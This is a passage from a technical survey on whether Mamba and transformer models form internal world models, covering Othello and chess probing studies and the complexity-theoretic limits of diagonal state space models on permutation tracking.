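Vafa and colleagues suspected that a network that does not extrapolate from the board extrapolates from the set of legal next moves, because pre-training on random play rewards only the prediction of those moves. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves, so even perfect prediction of the next move does not require the network to tell them apart.

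Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks group states by legal moves by splitting D-IB into two scores. The first covers pairs of inputs whose states differ but have the same legal moves, and the second covers pairs whose legal moves also differ. If the networks group states by legal moves, the first score should be lower. It was lower for all five networks on both the lattice and Othello, and they report that every gap was statistically significant. Mamba's first and second scores were 0.764 and 0.933 on the lattice, and 0.485 and 0.729 on Othello. Mamba-2's were 0.778 and 0.920 on the lattice, and 0.553 and 0.694 on Othello.

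The effect is real, but it explains very little of Mamba's shortfall on Othello. Mamba's overall D-IB there is 0.728, almost identical to its 0.729 on pairs with different legal moves, which is possible only if pairs with the same legal moves make up less than 1% of the total. On the lattice, the same arithmetic puts their share at about 40%, and the grouping accounts for roughly half of Mamba's shortfall. On Othello, Mamba confuses many boards that it would have to distinguish just to pick a legal move.

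In a separate experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba model, pre-trained on one million games, to output the whole board. It struggled to get all 64 squares right, but its board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Vafa (2025), in a thread about the paper, describes such models as building "enough of" the board to find the next legal moves. Part of this gap comes from the measures themselves, because a single wrong disc spoils an exact match and many discs don't affect which moves are legal. The gap is still consistent with the earlier finding that Othello transformers sometimes compute the legal moves before the board is complete.

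### A decodable board that new tasks barely use

These results seem to conflict with the probing work on transformers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested the original Othello-GPT, and a linear probe decoded the board state with 98.6% accuracy.

A network can have a board this easy to read and still do badly on the inductive bias probe, because a linear probe gets much more supervision. *How High Is 0.6?* fitted its linear probe on about 4,800 positions with every square labelled. In Vafa and colleagues' test, the network is fine-tuned on 100 yes-or-no answers, with no indication that they relate to a board.

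The activations also encode information besides the board, such as the latest move and the order of earlier ones. Suppose the lattice walk "R" has the label 1. From this example alone, the label could depend on being at position 2, on the walk ending in R or on the walk having length one. If the other features are as prominent as the position, fine-tuning may attach the label to them, and the model will then give a different answer for "R, R, L" although it ends in the same place. A probe finds the position because it is trained on thousands of labels, which average out the other features.

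Successful edits don't settle the matter either. They show that a network uses its board to choose moves, which is the task it was trained on. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found a similar gap in a transformer trained on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities. A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates, which the network had never seen. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by fine-tuning on one task at a time. Fine-tuning on angles let the network use the new cities in all seven tasks, but fine-tuning on distances let it use them only for distances.

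### Objections to the test

Park's result shows how much can depend on the choice of fine-tuning task. Giving each board a random label is an odd task, because few things anyone would want to know about an Othello position are random functions of it. Vafa and colleagues also tried three more natural questions: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and who is ahead along the edges. Pre-training helped a great deal on these. Mamba's accuracy on the first question rose from 81.6% to 93.7%, and Mamba-2's rose from 82.1% to 97.0%, the best of the five. Mamba-2 was also best on the second question, with 97.6%.

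Vafa and colleagues report correlations of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960 between accuracy on the three questions and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better. But they give the correlations without signs, and calculating them from the ten rows of their tables gives the same values, but negative, so networks with higher ratios transferred worse. Much of this comes from the untrained RNN, whose D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network exceeds 5. Without it, the correlations are still negative, at around −0.5. The claim that the probe predicts performance on new tasks therefore lacks support on Othello, but the transfer results are decent evidence that Mamba models reuse information about the board.

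The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. Mamba's two scores added up to 1.28 with 10 examples and 1.52 with 500. With 500 examples, Mamba-2 reached 1.53 and the transformer 1.43. Increasing the number of fine-tuning steps from 50 to 500 made little difference to any of the three. All five architectures used the same learning rate, which weakens the comparison between them.

The sharpest public dispute concerns a different experiment in the same paper. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, but when they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different nonsensical law for each sample of systems. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to the set-up. The original model cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn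 from scratch which bins were neighbours, which it never fully did. When they used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training contexts and limited attention to the immediate past, the transformer learned Newtonian forces. With a long context, it instead fitted ellipses to the whole orbit. In his blog post *kepler newton*, Ziming Liu concludes more generally that a network can fail a test for Newton's model because it has learned Kepler's.

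Liu and colleagues did not test Othello or any Mamba model, but the lesson still applies. Vafa and colleagues concede that their method can only test a world model that the researcher specifies in advance. Vafa told MIT that the team was not asking what such models are capable of, only "have they done it so far?", which leaves open whether better training could fix the failures. That is a fair defence of the measurements, but it limits them to these networks, which are small and trained on only one game.

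Requiring the exact state is especially strict for a recurrent network. R-IB penalises keeping too much information as well as too little. A Mamba model whose memory held a perfect board and the order of the last few moves would have everything it needs to play, but its R-IB score would still drop whenever fine-tuning picked up on the order.

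## Chess transcripts: Mamba and a transformer trained on the same games

The Othello networks trained on random legal play had only the rules to learn. Most text records what people chose to do, so a model trained on it has to predict habits as well as rules. Chess games between people can test this harder case, and in 2024 the hobbyist HaileyStormC used them to compare a Mamba with a transformer of the same size. The comparison built on an earlier transformer, Chess-GPT, which had been probed much more extensively than the Mamba later was.

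### Chess-GPT

Li and colleagues had decoded the Othello board much less accurately from a model trained on championship games than from one trained on random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the championship model had seen too few games. Karvonen took 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as the championship model had seen, and trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character of each transcript.

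The transcripts use Portable Game Notation, in which a move such as "Nf3" gives the piece (N for a knight, no letter for a pawn) and the square where it lands. The 16-layer model received no board and no rules, but 99.8% of its moves were legal. It usually beat the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, roughly 1300 on the Elo rating scale. Karvonen checked 100 of its games, and by the tenth turn none of them matched a game in the training data.

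Karvonen then fitted a linear probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe assigned a residual-stream vector to one of 13 classes, one for an empty square and 12 for the six piece types of the player to move and of the opponent. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games, and they classified 99.6% of squares correctly in another 10,000. Probes on an untrained copy of the network reached 74.7%. That baseline is high because at least half of a chess board is always empty and many pieces spend most of the game where they started. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) left pieces on their starting squares out of one analysis because their presence correlates with position in the transcript.

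A probe can also have high accuracy per square and still get many whole boards wrong. A commenter on Karvonen's earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, pointed out that the 99.2% reported there could mean that only half of all positions were entirely right. At 99.6%, the probe averages about one error in every four boards, so at least 74% of its boards must be perfect.

To test whether the model uses this board, Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe direction from the activations. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the edited model's moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared with 40.5% of the unedited model's moves. In the 8-layer model, editing only the fifth layer gave 85.5% legal moves, while editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, barely above the 41.0% without any edit.

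This helps to explain a result that seems to contradict Karvonen's. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess transformers and concluded that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of them. They read the board from the last layer, where Karvonen's edits had almost no effect. One of their adversaries chose moves to make the board probe as inaccurate as possible, but it was poor at provoking illegal moves. When it succeeded against the model trained on 16 million Lichess games, only 19% of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. The model played the rest even though they were illegal on that board too. Chess-GPT probably uses the board in its middle layers to choose a move, after which the copy left in the last layer has little influence.

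### Equal size, same games

HaileyStormC first trained an 11-million-parameter Mamba on 18.8 million games. It won 37.7% of its games against Stockfish's weakest level, while one of Karvonen's transformers, with more than twice as many parameters, had won less than 20% after training on a similar number of games. The two models differed in data, size and training settings, so the comparison proved little about the architectures. HaileyStormC then used computing time from a sponsor to train a Mamba and a transformer, each with 50 million parameters, on the same games with the same schedule. HaileyStormC, who publishes on Hugging Face as HaileyStorm, uploaded the project's probe data in early May 2024.

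The games again came from Lichess, but HaileyStormC filtered them more heavily, keeping only games that White won. In the largest set, 46.8 million games, White was rated between 1500 and 2400. The models trained on smaller sets of stronger games during the phases when the learning rate fell. HaileyStormC also removed the move numbers, which left a vocabulary of 28 characters. Each model trained on 97.4 million games in total.

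The final Mamba had 29 layers, a width of 512 and 32 memory cells per channel, twice the standard number. If the blocks double their width as usual, each layer's recurrent state holds 32,768 numbers, far more than are needed to represent a board. HaileyStormC had tried a narrower model with 48 layers and a wider one with 19, and both played worse.

HaileyStormC tested the models mostly against lc0, an engine that combines a neural network with move search, using a network slightly weaker than Stockfish's weakest level. Mamba had a higher win rate than the transformer throughout training. At two late checkpoints, Mamba also played 1,000 games against Stockfish and did better than the transformer on every measure, including the share of illegal moves.

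Mamba's lead is small: against lc0 from the normal starting position, it won 74.9% of games and the transformer won 71.2%. If those matches also ran to 1,000 games, the gap is a little under two standard errors, which accounts for random variation between games but not between training runs. HaileyStormC trained each final model once and describes searching for a good shape for Mamba but not for the transformer. The result is better evidence that Mamba can match a transformer on this task than that it can outperform one.

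The notation may help Mamba here. An Othello transcript omits the captures, but "Nf3" names both the piece and its new square, so a Mamba layer can write "knight on f3" without reading from its memory. The square the knight left is harder to identify, because the notation omits it unless two knights could legally make the move. Suppose knights on b1 and f3 are both a knight's move from d2, but the one on f3 can't legally move because it shields its king from a rook. The transcript then contains only "Nd2", and a reader needs the positions of the king and the rook to know that b1 is now empty.

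### Twenty random moves

When Karvonen also started games with 20 random legal moves, the 16-layer Chess-GPT's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. The rules are the same from such a position, so a model that kept an exact board and judged it well should lose little. Random openings don't have this effect on every player. Under the earlier post, Karvonen reported that Stockfish at level 2 won 81.2% of games against level 0, both from the normal start and after 20 random moves.

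HaileyStormC repeated the test with both new models.

| Player | Opponent | Normal start | After 20 random moves | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-GPT, 16 layers | Stockfish level 0 | 69.6% | 16.7% | 24% |
| HaileyStormC's transformer | Weak lc0 | 71.2% | 42.4% | 60% |
| HaileyStormC's Mamba | Weak lc0 | 74.9% | 45.6% | 61% |
| Stockfish level 2 | Stockfish level 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 100% |

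The win rates of Mamba and the transformer fell by almost the same proportion, which suggests a common cause in the data or the training task. Mamba's fixed-size memory does not seem to have made it more dependent on familiar positions than the transformer. HaileyStormC takes the similar decline as a sign that Mamba's internal state is stable, but two models can decline by similar amounts for different reasons.

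Both models clearly depend to some extent on familiar positions. It is less clear whether they lose track of the rules in unfamiliar ones, because win rate depends on both the legality and the quality of moves. A model can lose after a random opening because it represents the board incorrectly, evaluates unusual positions badly, or imitates the weak players who usually reach them.

Karvonen found good evidence that Chess-GPT plays poorly after random openings partly because it imitates weak players. A linear probe for player strength classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill. Adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the win rate in these games from 16.7% to 43.2%, recovering half of the lost wins. The model had therefore kept some ability to play these positions that it was not using.

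Balogh and Jelasity found that illegal moves also became more common in positions unlike those in training. Their Lichess transformer played Black against an opponent that moved at random. It made an illegal move in 11% of games that started with ten moves copied from a training game, and in 50% of games that started with 60 random moves. Against an opponent that sought out its illegal moves, the rate rose from under 40% with the first kind of start to 86% with the second. The model had looked nearly perfect on ordinary games, so whatever rules it had learned held only near the positions it had trained on.

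The performance of HaileyStormC's models may have fallen less than Chess-GPT's for several reasons. HaileyStormC credits cleaner data and the use of Lichess games instead of Stockfish games. The use of Lichess games can't explain the difference, because the Chess-GPT in this test also trained on them. The rating filter is a more plausible cause, since it left fewer weak players to imitate. The opponents also differed. HaileyStormC's models played a weak neural network, which may have stumbled in unfamiliar positions, whereas Chess-GPT played Stockfish, which did not. The figures can therefore be used to compare HaileyStormC's two models with each other, but not to compare Mamba with Chess-GPT.

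HaileyStormC also inserted ten random moves at different points and found that they did the most damage at the start of the game. Timing probably explains part of this, because a player who is already far ahead by move 25 can still win after some bad moves. The legal-move rate after random openings would better measure how well the model follows the rules, but HaileyStormC discusses these tests in terms of win rates.

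### Three quantities in place of 64 squares

HaileyStormC trained linear probes on the activations of the 50-million-parameter Mamba, using 14,000 games for training and 5,000 for testing. One probe predicted lc0's evaluation of the position after Mamba's latest move, and another predicted how much that move had changed the evaluation. A third predicted the material balance, which is the value of one side's pieces minus the value of the other's, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. HaileyStormC did not probe individual squares and listed this as future work.

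Heatmaps show accuracy by layer and move number. Accuracy was highest for material balance. It was so high that HaileyStormC raised it to the fifth power to make the differences visible, which turns 99% into 95% and 95% into 77%. HaileyStormC concludes that Mamba tracks the strength of the position effectively and finds some evidence that it tracks where the pieces are.

There are reasons to read the heatmaps more cautiously. HaileyStormC gives no results for an untrained Mamba, and the probes on Chess-GPT's untrained copy show how accurate a probe can be when the model has learned nothing. HaileyStormC also doesn't specify whether the activations came from the residual stream or the recurrent state, or how close a prediction of a continuous quantity had to be to count as accurate. Mamba won about three quarters of its games against lc0, so a probe that always predicted an advantage for Mamba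 late in the game would often be right. Most moves change the evaluation only a little, so a probe for the change could do well by always predicting almost no change.

Some of the labels also look strange. Across 1,500 games, HaileyStormC found minimal correlation between lc0's evaluation and the material balance, and described this as expected. A player who is a queen ahead is usually winning, so one would expect a strong correlation. Either the games had unusually little variation in material or one of the targets was computed incorrectly.

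In the heatmaps, the probes already did well in the first layer for some of the game. HaileyStormC takes this as evidence that Mamba can build and use a representation of the game within a single layer, but an easy probe target would produce the same pattern. In Chess-GPT, by contrast, the board became fully decodable only at layer 6 of 8 or layer 12 of 16.

### Counting material without a board

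Material balance is at least partly a fact about the board, because the transcript marks a capture with an "x" without naming the captured piece. Consider two short games in HaileyStormC's format:

- e4 d5 exd5 Qxd5 Nc3 a6 Nxd5
- e4 d5 exd5 Nf6 Nc3 Nxd5 Nxd5

In both games White captures twice and Black once, and both transcripts end with the same four characters. White takes a pawn and Black takes one back. White's knight then takes a queen in the upper game, putting White 9 points ahead, and a knight in the lower game, putting White 3 points ahead. Counting captures gives the same result for both games, so an exact material count requires some information about what stood on d5.

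It requires much less than tracking the whole board, though. When a move captures on a square, the captured piece must be the last one that landed there, or the one that started there if none has landed since. A model can therefore keep one record per square of the latest arrival and ignore which squares pieces leave. (Castling and promotion need small additions, and a pawn captured en passant is not on the capturing pawn's new square, but the captured piece is always a pawn.) This suits Mamba's gated update well, because each arrival overwrites the old record regardless of its content. A higher layer can then read the record at each capture and add the piece's value to a running total.

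Such notes would represent the board poorly. At the end of the upper game, they would show a white knight on b1, c3 and d5, although a single knight has visited all three squares. The material count would still be correct, so a probe for material balance would miss the error, but a probe for whether there is a knight on c3 would detect it.

A rough count needs even less. Players usually trade pieces of equal value, so the difference in captures between the two sides gives a fair estimate, and early in the game a guess of zero is often correct. A fading sum over the "x" characters, which mark captures, could supply both estimates. Accuracy was high almost everywhere in the heatmap, so it is hard to tell whether Mamba's memory held an exact count or these correlates.

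### The missing square-level probe

Before HaileyStormC reached the final model, the script that let the Mamba models play against engines had a bug: it used the wrong token for the character "c", which names a column of the board. The models' results stagnated early in training, so HaileyStormC searched for a better Mamba shape, using a learning rate that was far too low. Because of the bug, the wrong model also advanced from one round of that search to the next, which led to poor choices for the second version of the 50-million-parameter Mamba. HaileyStormC later fixed the script and repeated every evaluation for which a checkpoint still existed. The published results for the final model therefore come from working code, but the search for its shape was less systematic than it would otherwise have been. HaileyStormC also thinks the learning rate fell too early in the main training run.

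The one intervention on Mamba's activations did not use the probes. HaileyStormC subtracted the average activations in lost games from the average in won games, and added a multiple of the difference to Mamba's activations as it played. The results were mixed, with slight improvements in some conditions. Even a large improvement would not have shown that Mamba uses a material count or an evaluation to choose its moves. Showing that would require changing the decoded quantity itself, as Karvonen did by deleting a piece.

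Nobody appears to have published a square-by-square probe of a chess SSM since. *ChessMamba*, a later hobby engine with 16.8 million parameters, comes with only match results. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained recurrent models to output every square directly, so the models did not develop a board representation unprompted. Research on transformers has already moved on to how they compute the board. Mei, in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style model does this.

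The missing experiment would need little compute, because HaileyStormC published the trained checkpoints of both models. It would fit Karvonen's 64 classifiers separately to the residual stream and the recurrent state, use an untrained Mamba for comparison, and report separate scores for squares that a piece has recently left. Mamba could also be tested without a probe. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) showed that, with suitable notation, simple prompts can reveal parts of a model's board state. In HaileyStormC's notation, one could give Mamba a game followed by the letter "N" and check whether its knights can legally reach the squares to which it gives the highest probability. Doing this after random openings would separate knowledge of the rules from playing strength, which the win rates could not do.

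## Permutation composition: what Mamba's update rule cannot express

Some descriptions of change give only a rearrangement, so the result depends on the previous arrangement. A chess move such as "Nf3", by contrast, names the piece and its new square.

Permutation composition is the task of reading a list of rearrangements and giving the final order of the items. It is the standard hard case of state tracking. For example, if cups A, B and C start in positions 1, 2 and 3, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 gives B, C, A. Doing the same two swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B.

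As with the Othello board, Mamba has room to store the state, since the 120 possible arrangements of five cups fit in 7 bits, but the arrangement is difficult to update.

### Why diagonal matrices lose the order

A linear memory can track the cups if its transition matrices can move numbers between cells. Let three cells record the position of cup A, so that (1, 0, 0) means position 1. The matrix for the first swap exchanges the first two cells and gives (0, 1, 0). The matrix for the second swap exchanges the last two and gives (0, 0, 1), which is correct because A ends up third. Applying the matrices in the opposite order gives (0, 1, 0), which is also correct. The product of the matrices depends on their order in the same way as the cups' final positions depend on the order of the swaps.

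Mamba's transition matrices are diagonal, so they commute. If the update for one token scales a cell's existing content by 0.9 and the update for another scales it by 0.5, the two together scale it by 0.45 in either order. In the first layer, each matrix depends only on the current token, so the product can reflect how often each kind of token occurred but not their order.

Order still gets into the memory through the input term. After two tokens the recurrent state is

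h_2 = A_2 A_1 h_0 + A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2

The second term contains A_2 but not A_1, so the result can depend on the order of the tokens. Suppose a cell starts at 0, and each token halves its value and then adds 1 for one kind of swap or 2 for the other. Adding 1 and then 2 leaves 2.5 in the cell, while adding 2 and then 1 leaves 2. If each token instead multiplied the value by 0.1 and added a different digit for each kind of swap, the cell's digits would list the swaps from latest to earliest, until the cell ran out of precision.

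A list of swaps is not yet an arrangement of cups, though. The general formula is

h_n = Σ_j (A_n ⋯ A_(j+1)) B_j x_j

Each token adds its own term to the state, and later tokens only rescale that term. The first layer can therefore store a record of the moves, but higher layers have to work out their combined effect.

### The theorem

Merrill and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of such layers can do this for sequences of any length. They treat state tracking as a word problem. The actions form a finite set, any two of them combine into an action in the set, and the task is to reduce a sequence of actions to the single action with the same effect. For the light switch, the word problem is parity. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form the group S5, so composing them is the S5 word problem.

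Their result is that no Mamba model can solve the S5 word problem at arbitrary length, provided that two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, are different. The same holds for S4, an earlier SSM whose transition matrix is the same at every token. (The name has nothing to do with the group of rearrangements of four objects.)

The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed regardless of sequence length. It also assumes that the matrices A, B, C and D (D adds the input directly to the output) are either constant, as in S4, or computed from the current input with a diagonal transition matrix A, as in Mamba and Mamba-2. Merrill and colleagues also cover non-diagonal transition matrices that a single fixed change of coordinates makes diagonal, since these commute too.

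The numbers have logarithmic precision, so a model reading n tokens stores each number in c·log n bits for some constant c. With c = 2, that is about 20 bits for a thousand tokens and 40 for a million. Precision on real hardware does not grow with the input, so the limit also applies to models with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. The last assumption is that rounding errors are negligible, so that the step-by-step update and the sum above give the same result.

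TC0 and NC1 are classes of problems that circuits of simple gates can solve. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which determines how long the computation takes if all gates work in parallel. A problem is in TC0 if it can be solved by circuits of constant depth whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates may have any number of inputs and include threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. In NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so it can increase by a fixed amount each time the input doubles.

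### Sketch of the proof

The first half of the proof shows that these SSMs are in TC0. Because the transition matrices are diagonal, each term in the sum for h_n involves only products of ordinary numbers. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply n numbers, add n numbers, and compute the normalisation and nonlinear functions between layers. Each layer therefore needs only constant depth, and so does a fixed number of layers. For S4, the products are powers of a single matrix, which such circuits can also compute. The argument fails for matrices that mix cells, since multiplying a sequence of permutation matrices is the S5 problem itself.

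The second half shows that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. The complexity theorist David Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a sequence of permutations of five objects. The composition problem is itself in NC1, because a circuit can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results the same way until one remains, which takes 10 rounds for a thousand permutations.

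The idea already works in part with three cups in the order A, B, C. Given two bits x and y, we swap positions 1 and 2 if x is 1, swap positions 2 and 3 if y is 1, and then repeat both steps. If either bit is 0, the remaining swaps cancel and the row ends as A, B, C. If both are 1, it ends as C, A, B, so the final order gives the value of "x and y".

To evaluate a longer formula, the outcome of one such routine has to serve as a move in the next. With three cups this soon fails, because the outcome is always a rotation of the whole row. Rotations of three cups commute, so doing two of them and then undoing both returns the row to its start. With five objects, one can choose two cycles through all five such that doing both and then undoing them in the same order gives another cycle through all five. This routine can be nested to any depth. Each level makes the sequence four times longer, so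 the total length stays polynomial for a formula of logarithmic depth.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) states that every problem in NC1 has very shallow circuits that turn an input into a sequence of permutations, and that the S5 answer for that sequence is the answer to the original problem. A TC0 circuit for S5 would therefore give TC0 circuits for everything in NC1, making the two classes equal. If the classes differ, no SSM covered by the first half can solve S5.

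Groups in which the nesting runs out after finitely many levels are called solvable. The rearrangements of three or four objects form a solvable group, but those of five do not. The smallest group that is not solvable is A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Its word problem is just as hard as S5's.

### Is the conjecture still open?

Complexity theorists widely believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody appears to have proved it as of early December 2026. AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory that autumn, so this one could have been settled too. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists OpenAI's results as of 7 October, has 40 families of results in theoretical computer science, including the Unique Games Conjecture and new bounds for depth-three circuits. None of them separates TC0 from NC1.

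Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post of 25 November, reports newer results, such as a proof that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but even that would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1. On 5 December, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, described the first proof that a natural problem needs Boolean circuits of more than linear size, with a bound of n times a power of log n. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require ruling out constant-depth threshold circuits of every polynomial size.

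A proof of the conjecture would make the theorem unconditional. If the conjecture is false, this argument that Mamba cannot solve S5 would no longer hold, but that would not show that Mamba can solve it, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what these models can do. Other results put Mamba well below that limit.

### Experiments with groups of 60 elements

Merrill and colleagues also trained models on the word problems of three groups. Each group has 60 elements, so the vocabulary size and the chance of guessing correctly are the same, and only the rule for combining elements differs. The first group, A5, is the hard case. The second, A4 × Z5, pairs the even rearrangements of four objects with a counter that goes back to 0 after 4. The order of combination matters in this group, but the group is solvable, so its word problem is in TC0. The third is addition modulo 60, where order makes no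 difference.

At each position, the model had to output the combined effect of all moves so far, which gave it much more feedback than a single answer at the end. Merrill and colleagues trained on sequences of one length, then a greater length, and so on, and always included all 3,600 possible pairs of elements. For each length, they recorded the smallest number of layers that solved at least 90% of the test sequences. A sequence counted as solved only if every position was correct, so with 20 positions and independent errors, a model needed about 99.5% accuracy per position to reach 90%.

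A one-layer recurrent network met the standard for all three groups at every length tested. The transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, for both A5 and A4 × Z5. The transformer always needed at least as many layers as Mamba and often more, so Mamba's recurrence seemed to help somewhat.

The fifth model was IDS4 (input-dependent S4), a linear SSM that Merrill and colleagues designed for the purpose. Its transition matrix is a full matrix computed from the current input, so it can exchange the contents of cells as in the cup example. They initialized the matrices close to the identity so that the memory persisted from the start of training. The update is still linear, and the matrices can be multiplied in pairs, so the model runs efficiently in parallel. One layer of IDS4 was enough for all three groups at every length, which makes the diagonal restriction the most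 likely cause of Mamba's failure.

*Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) proposes a layer with a nonlinear update formula taken from statistical filtering. One or two of these layers solved the A5 problem, while the linear SSMs and attention models in the comparison needed more layers for longer sequences. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that several newer linear RNNs with richer transition matrices also clearly beat transformers on A5.

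A model may not learn a solution in training even if its architecture can express it. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026), where training sequences had at most 60 tokens, a one-layer recurrent network struggled with addition modulo 60, and a two-layer one struggled with both that task and A4, although recurrent networks can express both. The success of one-layer recurrent networks in Merrill and colleagues' experiments therefore depended partly on the training set-up, and a model's failure on such a task is weak evidence about what its architecture can express.

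For the same reason, Merrill and colleagues could not explain why Mamba needed growing depth on A4 × Z5. Mamba might be unable to express a solution at fixed depth, or a solution might exist but be hard to learn.

### What Mamba can track: star-free languages

Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, settled this for Mamba without relying on any conjecture. They studied SSMs with diagonal transitions, no negative factors, and numbers stored with a fixed number of fractional bits. They asked which regular languages (sets of strings that some finite automaton recognises) such models can handle. Handling a language means outputting the set of possible next symbols at every position, much as an Othello model must output the legal moves.

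Their answer is that these models can handle a regular language, at any length, if and only if it is star-free. A star-free language can be defined using only individual symbols, concatenation and the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", without the star that means "repeat any number of times". The language 01, 0101, 010101 and so on is star-free because it consists of the strings that start with 0, end with 1 and contain neither 00 nor 11. The language of strings with an even number of 1s is not star-free. In general, a regular language is not star-free exactly when recognising it requires counting modulo some number.

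Tracking permutations always involves such counting. Swapping the same two cups repeatedly is like flipping the light switch, because the result depends on whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Any other rearrangement also returns the cups to their starting order after enough repetitions. Mamba therefore cannot track even two cups at arbitrary length with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision. The same limit applies to S5, A4 × Z5 and addition modulo 60, so the first of Merrill and colleagues' two explanations, that no solution exists, holds for all three.

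The positive half of the result matters as much for world models. Its building block is the "flip-flop" task, in which a string alternates between instructions (write, ignore, read) and bits. The bit after "read" must equal the one that followed the latest "write". For example, the bit after "write 1, ignore 0, read" must be 1.

Two SSM layers can do this. The first wipes its cell at every instruction, stores the new instruction and keeps it through the following bit, so the second layer receives each bit together with the instruction before it. If that instruction was "write", the second layer's gate wipes the old bit and the cell stores the new one. Otherwise the cell keeps the old bit. Sarrof and colleagues extend this construction to all star-free languages using a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which implies that every star-free automaton breaks down into parts like this one.

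Mamba models learned these solutions in training. A single-layer Mamba reached zero error on flip-flop after about 1,400 steps, even with longer gaps between writing and reading than it saw in training. In earlier work, transformers still made occasional mistakes after 10,000 steps. Sarrof and colleagues suspect that Mamba's short convolution served as the first layer.

They then trained Mamba on 27 formal languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 100. They counted a string as correct only if the prediction was right at every position. Mamba learned all 11 star-free languages and generalised well to the longer strings. It did poorly on all seven regular languages that are not star-free. The other nine require counters that can grow without limit, as in checking that a string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Mamba learned these at the training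 lengths but generalised to longer strings less well than transformers did. A memory cell can keep such a count by adding and subtracting, but the count may grow beyond anything seen in training.

Nested brackets are a more demanding example. With eight kinds of bracket and a nesting depth of at most 10, a model has to track which kind is open at each level. Sarrof and colleagues prove that two SSM layers are enough, with the first counting the current depth and the second storing the last bracket opened at each depth. A two-layer Mamba trained on strings of up to 700 symbols was almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400.

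*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks by the kinds of update they involve. At the lowest level, nothing changes once it is written. The next level, which corresponds to star-free languages, allows overwriting, but only "by value", as in "put the red ball in box 2". Tasks above that let variables affect one another to a limited extent, and tasks at the top, including S5, have no restriction. "Swap the contents of boxes 2 and 4" is not a write by value, because the new contents depend on the old. Mamba's gated update handles overwriting at any length but has trouble with swaps.

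### How transformers compose permutations

Transformers without extra reasoning steps are also in TC0, so they face the same limit on S5. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how transformers still solve the task at limited length. They fine-tuned language models to output the arrangement after every step, using a million sequences of 100 permutations of either three or five objects. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small pre-trained transformer.

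The models Li and colleagues studied appeared to combine stretches of moves. After the first layer, the vector at each token represents the combined effect of the last two moves, after the second layer the last four, after the third the last eight, and so on. Seven such rounds cover 100 moves. This works because moves can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order. For example, one can combine moves 1 and 2, combine moves 3 and 4, and then combine the two results. Li and colleagues found no sign that the models update the arrangement one move per layer, which would take 100 layers for 100 moves.

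Activation patching and linear probing both support this. Li and colleagues changed the first move of a sequence, then restored the original activations for all tokens up to some point. The stretch of early tokens that no longer affected the answer grew roughly exponentially with layer depth. The share of positions where a linear probe correctly identified the current arrangement also grew roughly exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues stress that the algorithm must produce these patterns, but that finding them does not prove the model uses it.

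Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which halves the possible answers, and then found the rest by combining stretches of the sequence. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, though those that skipped the odd-or-even step usually handled somewhat longer sequences.

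For three objects, a constant-depth solution exists that tracks the parity of the swaps and counts rotations modulo 3. Li and colleagues found no model that used it, so even when a solution for all lengths exists in theory, training may produce one that works only up to a certain length.

These results also mean that a probe can fail to find a world state that the model is computing correctly. In a model that combines stretches of moves, the vector at move 50 after the third layer represents the effect of moves 43 to 50. The current arrangement also depends on the first 42 moves, so a probe for it would fail there, while a probe for the effect of the last eight moves would succeed.

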